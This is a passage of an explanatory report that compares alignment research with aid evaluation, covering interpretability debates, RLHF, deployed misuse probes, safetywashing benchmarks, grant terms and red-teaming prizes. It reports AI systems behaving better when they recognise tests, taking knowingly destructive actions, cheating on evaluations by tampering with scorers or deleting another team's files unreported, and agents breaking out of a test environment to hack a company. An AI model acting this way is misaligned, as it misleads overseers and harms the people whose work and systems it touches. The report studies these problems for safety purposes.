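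He also doubted that a complete inventory of a model's internal features would show whether it was safe. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may mean that the model is dangerous or only that it recognises guns. He thought other methods were more promising. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had found deception in a model, its researchers would far more likely have used ordinary prompts than interpretability alone. He also argued that even complete understanding would not be enough, since people understand nuclear weapons and are still in danger from them.

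Segerie wanted Nanda's list to include harms as well. Interpretability might give developers a false sense of control, help them build more powerful models, or draw people away from better work. At one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability.

Richard Ngo, another researcher, replied in the comments that this was the wrong way to judge new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He thought alignment researchers spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted and too little pursuing questions that gave useful feedback. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. His defence resembles Weiss's idea of enlightenment and has the same weakness, because a funder who accepts it can never conclude that the research has failed.

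Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also avoided reasoning backwards in detail, but he wanted researchers to test their tools on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because anyone who had misunderstood the model would fail. Ryan Greenblatt said that success in mechanistic interpretability, which builds up an explanation from a model's smallest parts, would mean researchers could explain almost any part picked at random. He estimated that a full account of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 200,000 pages. He thought the field was very far from that.

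A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, grants that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt. But it expects him to show that interpretability would fail to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures. To spend its money elsewhere, a funder only has to think that another project would do more good.

Around January 2025, Segerie reviewed his post and marked how well each claim had held up. He kept most of his criticism about untested steps. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model, and he noted that the first major studies of deception in AI had not come from interpretability. But "out of reach" now seemed a little too strong, partly because simple probes had done surprisingly well at catching models that researchers had trained to misbehave. He withdrew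 much of his criticism about side effects. He thought he had probably been wrong that interpretability was harmful, and was fairly sure he had been wrong that useful results would be too dangerous to publish.

### Google DeepMind changes course

By late 2025 Nanda was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It would now work on specific safety problems with whatever method was simplest.

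The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of the change. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features, in the hope that people can recognise them. For much of 2024 the team tried to improve these networks, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt the original activity from a small number of features. The score improved, but nobody knew how good it had to be or what a better score would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the decision, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year.

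The researchers had assumed that probes built on these features would handle unfamiliar text better than ordinary probes. They then tested this prediction and found it mostly false. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. The team cut back its work on autoencoders.

Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model ran, which partly suppressed its recognition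 of tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. This was a real use of interpretability by a developer, but it corrected a measurement, and someone still had to act on the corrected result to make the model safer.

The DeepMind team now starts each focused project with a theory of change and picks an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests. It then finds a task on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. It tries to drop directions that show no promise within about two weeks. The team admits that the link to stronger models is still an assumption.

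So one team did revise its chain when a link looked weak, but it announced the change more than two years after Segerie's critique. The team also thanked its colleague Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". It gave several reasons for the change, including more capable models to study, so it is unclear how much the outside criticism contributed. One reader thanked Nanda for announcing the change, because "Most people pivot quietly". If that is true, other teams may have revised their plans without leaving a record.

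Other researchers did not accept the revision. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that methods nobody fully understands will stop working without warning as models change. As evidence of progress, he said his group had explained simple behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons each, whereas in 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels, to explain a behaviour of similar complexity. But his group had built new models designed to be easy to read, and he admitted that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that if researchers have to beat simple methods on a task, only work that does so will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

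The DeepMind team conceded part of this and said that some researchers should keep following their curiosity. Because researchers are pursuing both approaches, the field is less exposed to one bad assumption than if everyone had taken the same approach.

### Human feedback succeeds too well

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had the opposite history. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He assessed the results in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT.

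Christiano had not expected training on human judgments to solve alignment. Human raters can reward an answer that looks good but is wrong, and a model might behave well until it is too powerful to correct. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train on expensive human judgments, so he wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers would take these harder problems seriously. He also planned to build on it with methods such as debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers to help a human judge.

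Developers around the world then made RLHF a standard part of training chatbots before the follow-up research it was meant to prepare for was ready. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start producing interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about 100.

People still disagree about whether this made AI safer. Christiano thought RLHF had fixed common faults and helped people work on deeper ones. Critics feared that it would hide problems, because it trains models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, and some harmful behaviour looks fine. He replied that without RLHF developers would have hidden the same faults with cruder fixes, and that researchers could still train models without it. Neither side could observe what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano himself warned against treating progress in RLHF as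 progress in alignment.

The argument about speed included numerical estimates, but they were guesses. Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One commenter replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano called this unreasonable until it became clear that the commenter was assuming total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%.

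They then estimated how much later powerful AI would arrive if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks, and the commenter said eight to 16. If RLHF deserves half the credit, the commenter's figures imply that it accounts for four to eight weeks. Christiano would give it much less credit, because he thought ChatGPT would have had nearly the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead. He thought two other factors mattered more: the chat interface was free, and the public hadn't noticed how good earlier models were.

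The best available comparison was between two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained to imitate answers that people rated highly and the other trained with full RLHF. Christiano saw a modest difference, while some users found ChatGPT clearly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the comparison could not show how much difference full RLHF made.

Christiano thought the stronger case for harm was that people who cared about safety had helped to train language models at all. A chain for RLHF would leave out that harm even if it listed every consequence of the method, because the harm would come from where the researchers worked and what else they did there.

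### What developers have adopted since 2025

Recent papers from the companies show which methods reach products and why. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that now help detect people trying to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Researchers had introduced the simplest kind of probe in 2016, so the step from paper to product took about ten years.

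Much of the work addressed problems that a laboratory demonstration would not reveal. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because older designs averaged their scores over the whole text. If one word in 1,000 scores ten and the rest score zero, the average is 0.01 and the probe does not flag the text. Kramár and colleagues built versions that respond to the highest-scoring word or short passage instead. They also had the probe pass uncertain cases, less than 10% of the total, to a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. But their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

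Interpretability had reached a product by a route missing from Nanda's list, since none of his arguments concerns malicious users. The evidence is also weak support for the hope behind much of that list, because a hacker writes the request but doesn't control the model's internal activity, whereas a deceptive model might learn to alter its own. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a November paper on similar probes, leaves open whether they would work against models that try to evade them and how well they would transfer to other deployed systems.

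Low cost seems to have helped the probes, which add almost nothing to the expense of running a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique with a low "safety tax", one that is easy to install and does little damage to the model's abilities. The paper does not measure adoption, but its argument fits what happened in the American cities, where departments kept changes that suited an existing routine. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) excludes several research areas, including the mathematical study of idealised agents, because they are not yet mature enough for the company to be confident that they will help. The company offers to include them if the evidence improves.

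Anthropic now uses interpretability when it assesses its own models. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analysis indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic had adopted the method and learned something from it, but still released a model with the fault.

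Outsiders can see much less of how developers train their models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the same release, lists the training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares how open and checkable several companies' system cards are, but does not assess the models. Public evidence is therefore skewed towards the methods that companies like to write about. Finding out how often developers adopt alignment research would require a list of methods that had worked in tests and a truthful answer from each developer about whether it uses each one.

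Some research plans leave out adoption. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, gives a theory of change for pragmatic interpretability in which researchers develop monitoring tools that have "immediate, measurable impact" on safety, with no step where a developer decides to install them.

A safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use, makes such gaps easier to see. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sets one out as a diagram that starts with the overall claim and works down to the evidence for each part. A probe would appear as evidence for one claim about one system, so its supporters would have to show that the developer had installed it and that it worked in that system. A careless author could still leave out a claim, just as planners left out assumptions.

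### Where the comparison with aid breaks down

Some alignment researchers work for the company that will use their results. Kramár and colleagues could test their probes on Gemini itself, and they did not have to persuade a distant ministry to use them. This should make adoption much easier than it was for Kenya's animal health workers. But it ties the research to a company that profits from more capable AI, which is how RLHF came to have its commercial effects.

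Software can also spread faster than boreholes. Another developer can read about a method and try it within weeks, so a reasonable plan may be out of date within months. Copying the idea is only part of the work, though, because a probe is fitted to the internals of one particular model and each developer has to train its own.

A hand pump gives the same flow whether or not an engineer is watching, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. A developer can therefore get a misleading test result even if everyone involved is honest.

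The last and most serious difference is that aid evaluators can compare child illness in 40 villages with pumps and 40 without, but the world may get only one chance to see whether alignment research prevented a catastrophe. If the research halved the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 82% to 90%, so ten such years would be only weak evidence that the research had worked. Funders therefore have to rely on evidence about the earlier links, and they can't revise the plan after the final one fails.

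### Verdicts on the three failures

Alignment research has the same compressed and untested steps, above all the jump from today's models to stronger ones. Researchers have debated that jump publicly and in unusual detail, and Google DeepMind changed its work after testing one of its assumptions. This is better than leaving a logframe's assumptions column blank, but nobody has yet shown that a method will work on a much more capable model that hides its behaviour.

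The criticism that planners assume their work will be adopted applies more to some written theories of change than to the main cases. Developers readily adopted human feedback and probes, partly because costs were low and the researchers were on their own staff. But both are successes, and methods that no company adopted would leave little record. Developers may also adopt a method for a purpose its supporters did not intend, as they did with probes.

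Nanda's list left out side effects, which critics then supplied. The feared harms of interpretability look smaller now than they did in 2023, even to the man who raised them. The side effects of training with human feedback may have been as important as its intended benefits, and the people who know the method best still disagree about how large they were. A funder should therefore ask how each alignment project could speed up AI development or hide a fault, but should not expect a precise answer.

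## Alignment research judged by indicators and grant terms

A funder can draw a sound results chain for an alignment project and still manage the project badly. In aid, plans became hard to change because funders wrote them into contracts, and paperwork grew because several bodies oversaw the same money. Recipients gamed measures when payment depended on them, and head offices that needed figures to defend themselves gave field staff less discretion. Whether alignment research develops the same problems depends partly on what people measure and what the grant agreements allow.

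### What the indicators stand in for

Nobody can observe how far a project has reduced the risk of catastrophe, so people judge it by papers, citations and scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. A paper on the deception probe would show that the team had finished something. Citations would show that other researchers had noticed it, including any who tried the probe and found that it failed. A benchmark score is more directly related to the risk because it measures a model's behaviour. But a better score is a sign of useful alignment work only if the benchmark measures something that matters and the score would not have risen without that work.

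Funders also consider past papers when deciding who gets money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants for their five most relevant outputs, such as publications, patents or products. This is a sensible check on competence, but it favours a team that published five papers on small models over one that spent two years learning that a method does not work.

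### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether safety scores rise anyway as models become more capable. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most from model to model. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

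| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (researchers use this test in work on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
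| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability and the amount of computing used in training. A developer could improve these scores by training a bigger model, without doing any alignment research. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

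Two measures intended to assess calibration could behave quite differently. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while model B is right 95% of the time but always states 85%. Only A is well calibrated, but B does better on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better. B gets 0.06 and A gets 0.24 because the score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

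Ren and colleagues wanted anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark to report these correlations. They doubted that advice on how to use a benchmark would be enough, because one bias test includes easier questions meant only for comparison, and Google DeepMind had still reported the result on those questions as a safety metric. They also suggested that researchers were presenting capability work as safety work to win grants. That would be gaming in the sense used in the aid literature, but they gave no figures for it.

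A property can be important even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. Users benefit, for example, when a model avoids misconceptions. But a high correlation suggests that a funder could do more good elsewhere, because ordinary progress will improve the score. A low correlation is not enough to make a benchmark good, as the study points out. Scores from coin tosses would have almost no correlation with capability. The study compared different models, so a researcher who tries a new method on a single model can still learn something from a benchmark such as TruthfulQA.

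The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and capability has since become harder to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look able to do a task when it has only exploited the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited results on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Anyone who repeated the safetywashing study today would first have to remove passes obtained by cheating, or the capabilities score would partly measure cheating.

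### A direct measure of cheating

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system passes a task's checks without doing what the task was for. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, do this. The *Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

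*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of agents in 11 simulated environments, in which the testers repeat each scenario variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

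OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

This indicator has several strengths. It records what agents do, whereas ETHICS tests knowledge of good conduct. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan is also an outside firm, while most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report by InternetUA.

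The figure is less precise than it looks. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% could therefore reflect consistent cheating in one scenario or occasional cheating in many, and a customer would want to know which. The difference between 0.8% and the 1.1% of another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, is too small to guide a choice, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is clearly real.

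The link between a model's cheating rate and catastrophe is an assumption. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes that assumption in its headline, from the report on the results. It has some support. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Even so, nobody knows how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a model's cheating rate drops from 8% to 4%.

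### If the cheating rate became a target

Suppose large customers agreed to buy only models with a cheating rate below 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 would qualify, but Gemini 4 Neon would not. Google could try to make its model more honest in general, or it could write hundreds of scenarios like Gray Swan's and train the model on those, which might not change how it behaves elsewhere. It could also make the model more inclined to give up, because an agent that does nothing does not cheat. Gray Swan could expose this last tactic by publishing the share of tasks each agent completed properly.

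In aid, the people who reported the figures gamed them, but in AI the model can do so too, even if its developer is honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved better when it recognised a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection did little to prevent cheating, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat.

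Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it, and so plants opportunities to cheat that a program can automatically detect an agent taking. This reliably counts how often agents take the planted opportunities, but an agent might avoid those and find other ways to cheat.

### What the grant agreements allow

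The Alignment Project is a coalition of governments, companies and charities that typically offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It began with £15 million, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards and a new total of £27 million. AISI is part of the British science ministry, DSIT, which uses a standard agreement for the projects it funds itself. Other members of the coalition may set different terms.

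On paper, that agreement comes close to a lock-frame. DSIT requires a table of milestones, each with a measure and a frequency in weeks, and a list of long-term outcomes. The recipient "may not make any changes to the Funded Activities". DSIT can change the activities or the size of the grant by giving notice, and can redefine the performance measures after a review. Both sides must sign a written variation for any other change. If DSIT thinks a team has made too little progress towards its measures, it can stop paying or demand money back, but it must first give the team a chance to fix any fault DSIT considers fixable.

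Suppose the university team has a one-year grant to improve its deception probe and finds in month 3 that the signal disappears in larger models. The best use of the remaining nine months may be to find out why, but under the grant agreement the team has to ask permission before changing its plan, just as the hand-pump manager had to after finding arsenic.

It might get a quicker and better-informed answer than he would. The ministry reviews each grant monthly, and its grant manager is one of AISI's research leads, who can understand why a missing signal matters. An AISI research sponsor also works with shortlisted applicants for four weeks on their full proposals, so somebody at the funder knows the reasoning behind the plan. How rigid the terms are in practice depends on how these people respond to requests, not just on their wording.

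Much of the agreement could apply to any public grant. It bars recipients from spending the money on lobbying, requires them to display the ministry's logo and gives the National Audit Office access to their records. This suggests that the rigidity comes mainly from general rules for public money, which Natsios also blamed at USAID, rather than from a view about how alignment research works.

The paperwork would burden small teams most. If a monthly report took £500 of staff time, a year of reports would use 12% of a £50,000 grant but only 0.6% of a £1 million grant. DSIT also pays in arrears. A team that spends £40,000 a month submits its claim by the tenth working day of the next month and can wait another 30 days after approval to be paid. Even if DSIT approved the claim at once, the team could have spent about £100,000 before any money arrived, which a university can afford more easily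 than a new charity. AISI allows payment in advance in exceptional cases. It also says it will settle how often to monitor each project while the proposal is being refined, so it could monitor small projects less often.

A research team usually deals with the funder directly, which is an important advantage over the hand-pump contractor because no organisation in between adds its own requirements. But AISI's demands are not limited to this programme, since it also expects progress updates against financial and non-financial metrics, and regular meetings, for its separate Challenge Fund.

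### A funder that changed course

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, has shown the opposite tendency. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out to show that developers could build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In April 2025, ARIA called for proposals for a new machine-learning organisation, a single non-profit that would receive £18 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. It then cancelled this part of the programme "as part of a strategic pivot" (*Safeguarded AI*) and redirected another part towards applications.

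ARIA said it changed the programme's direction because AI was advancing rapidly. The programme would now build a broader set of mathematical tools for checking systems and demonstrate them in cybersecurity. A new director, Nora Ammann, took over and rewrote the programme's central argument. ARIA did not change the contracts or funding of the teams working on the mathematical foundations. Its deputy chief executive said that "the enemy of ARIA is stasis", and the agency limits how long its programme directors serve (ARIA, 2026).

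A funder that works like this will not keep funding an approach that turns out to do harm. But teams that planned around the money lose it, and some good researchers may decide not to apply next time. ARIA's pivot also shows only that the funder can change direction freely, which is no evidence that its grantees can. DSIT's agreement likewise reserves most of the freedom to make changes for the funder. AISI gave researchers another reason for uncertainty when it told them that a programme similar to *The Alignment Project* was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

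### Prizes as payment by results

A prize pays for a result and leaves the method to the contestants. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards, and has paid out more than $1 million. In its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About a quarter of the contestants (1,179) succeeded at least once.

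Gray Swan's contests are close to the ideal case for payment by results. Someone can check a break soon after it happens, hardly anything comes between the work and the result, and the prize can motivate contestants who don't care about alignment. Gray Swan also uses the contests to find attacks for its own tests.

The prize still pays for an output, the discovery of weaknesses. Models become safer only if their developers fix those weaknesses, and even a low success rate can leave a model exposed. Attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded 0.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

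A prize for catching deceptive models would be much harder to run, because the judges would need to know which models were deceptive. They could plant deception in some models, much as Efroni plants opportunities to cheat, and pay for each deceptive model a contestant found. The winning method might then detect planted deception but miss deception that arises by accident in training.

### Too little accountability for results

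A funder that removed every milestone and let researchers report only what they chose to might keep supporting a line of work because it trusted them, and never learn that nothing came of it. Funders that require less reporting therefore have more reason to review afterwards what their grants achieved.

DSIT's agreement requires a lot of reporting but does little of this. Auditors can examine how a team used its grant for up to seven years after the agreement ends, but the regular performance reports stop when the funding does. The team submits a final report, and the Alignment Project's own staff assess whether it has met the agreed outcomes. Those staff chose the project and helped to shape it, so they have some reason to be generous, as aid agency staff often were when they rated their own projects. The timing is a bigger problem, because within a few months of a grant's end nobody can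 tell whether a developer will adopt a method or whether it will work on the next generation of models.

A later check need not be expensive. AISI could follow up all of its first 60 projects after three years, much as DellaVigna and colleagues followed up the trials in American cities. It could ask what each team had abandoned, whether any developer had used the work, and whether anyone had repeated the main result. The answers would be more credible if AISI published them for all 60 projects and had someone outside the coalition ask the questions. Teams would have less reason to exaggerate than they do in a monthly report, because their answers would not affect payments already made, but those hoping for another grant would still have some.

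### Where judgment should help

Honig found that field judgment had the greatest advantage over targets in unpredictable settings and for work that is hard to verify. Alignment research seems to meet both conditions. AI advanced fast enough to make ARIA drop an £18 million plan within about a year of announcing it, and no ministry can verify that research prevented a catastrophe. So researchers and their immediate funders should probably have more freedom than DSIT's agreement gives them. This is an inference from aid to a very different kind of work, and Honig's result depended heavily on a single agency.

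Ordinary milestones suit some alignment work because the results are easy to verify. An engineer can rerun a team's code, confirm that a dataset exists or count how many planted examples of cheating a detector catches. Milestones are less suited to choosing research questions, because a researcher may sense that a method is going nowhere months before she can prove it, and a milestone set earlier gives her a reason to continue.

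She has a stake in the choice, though, and may prefer a question that leads to more papers or to a job at an AI company. Someone has to test her reasons, and AISI's research leads know the field well enough to do it. But they may share the assumptions of the people they fund, so an occasional reviewer from outside the field would be useful.

### Verdicts on the four failures

Of the failures seen in aid, the gaming of indicators is the most likely to recur in alignment research. Many safety scores rise without any safety work, companies have a commercial reason to look safe, and models exploit tests. Cheating rates like Gray Swan's are worth publishing, but a funder or regulator should not make money depend on a single one.

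DSIT's grant terms risk holding teams to their original plans, while ARIA's recent conduct suggests much less of this risk. DSIT could reduce the risk by letting teams change their activities within an agreed aim if they report the change and the reason at the next monthly review.

Compliance work is likely to hinder small teams much more than large ones. Alignment funding has fewer layers of oversight than aid, so the burden should be lighter, but no one appears to have measured it.

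The loss of judgment seems less severe than in aid, as long as the people who approve changes understand the research. If general administrators took over AISI's grants under the same agreement, researchers would be in much the same position as the hand-pump manager.
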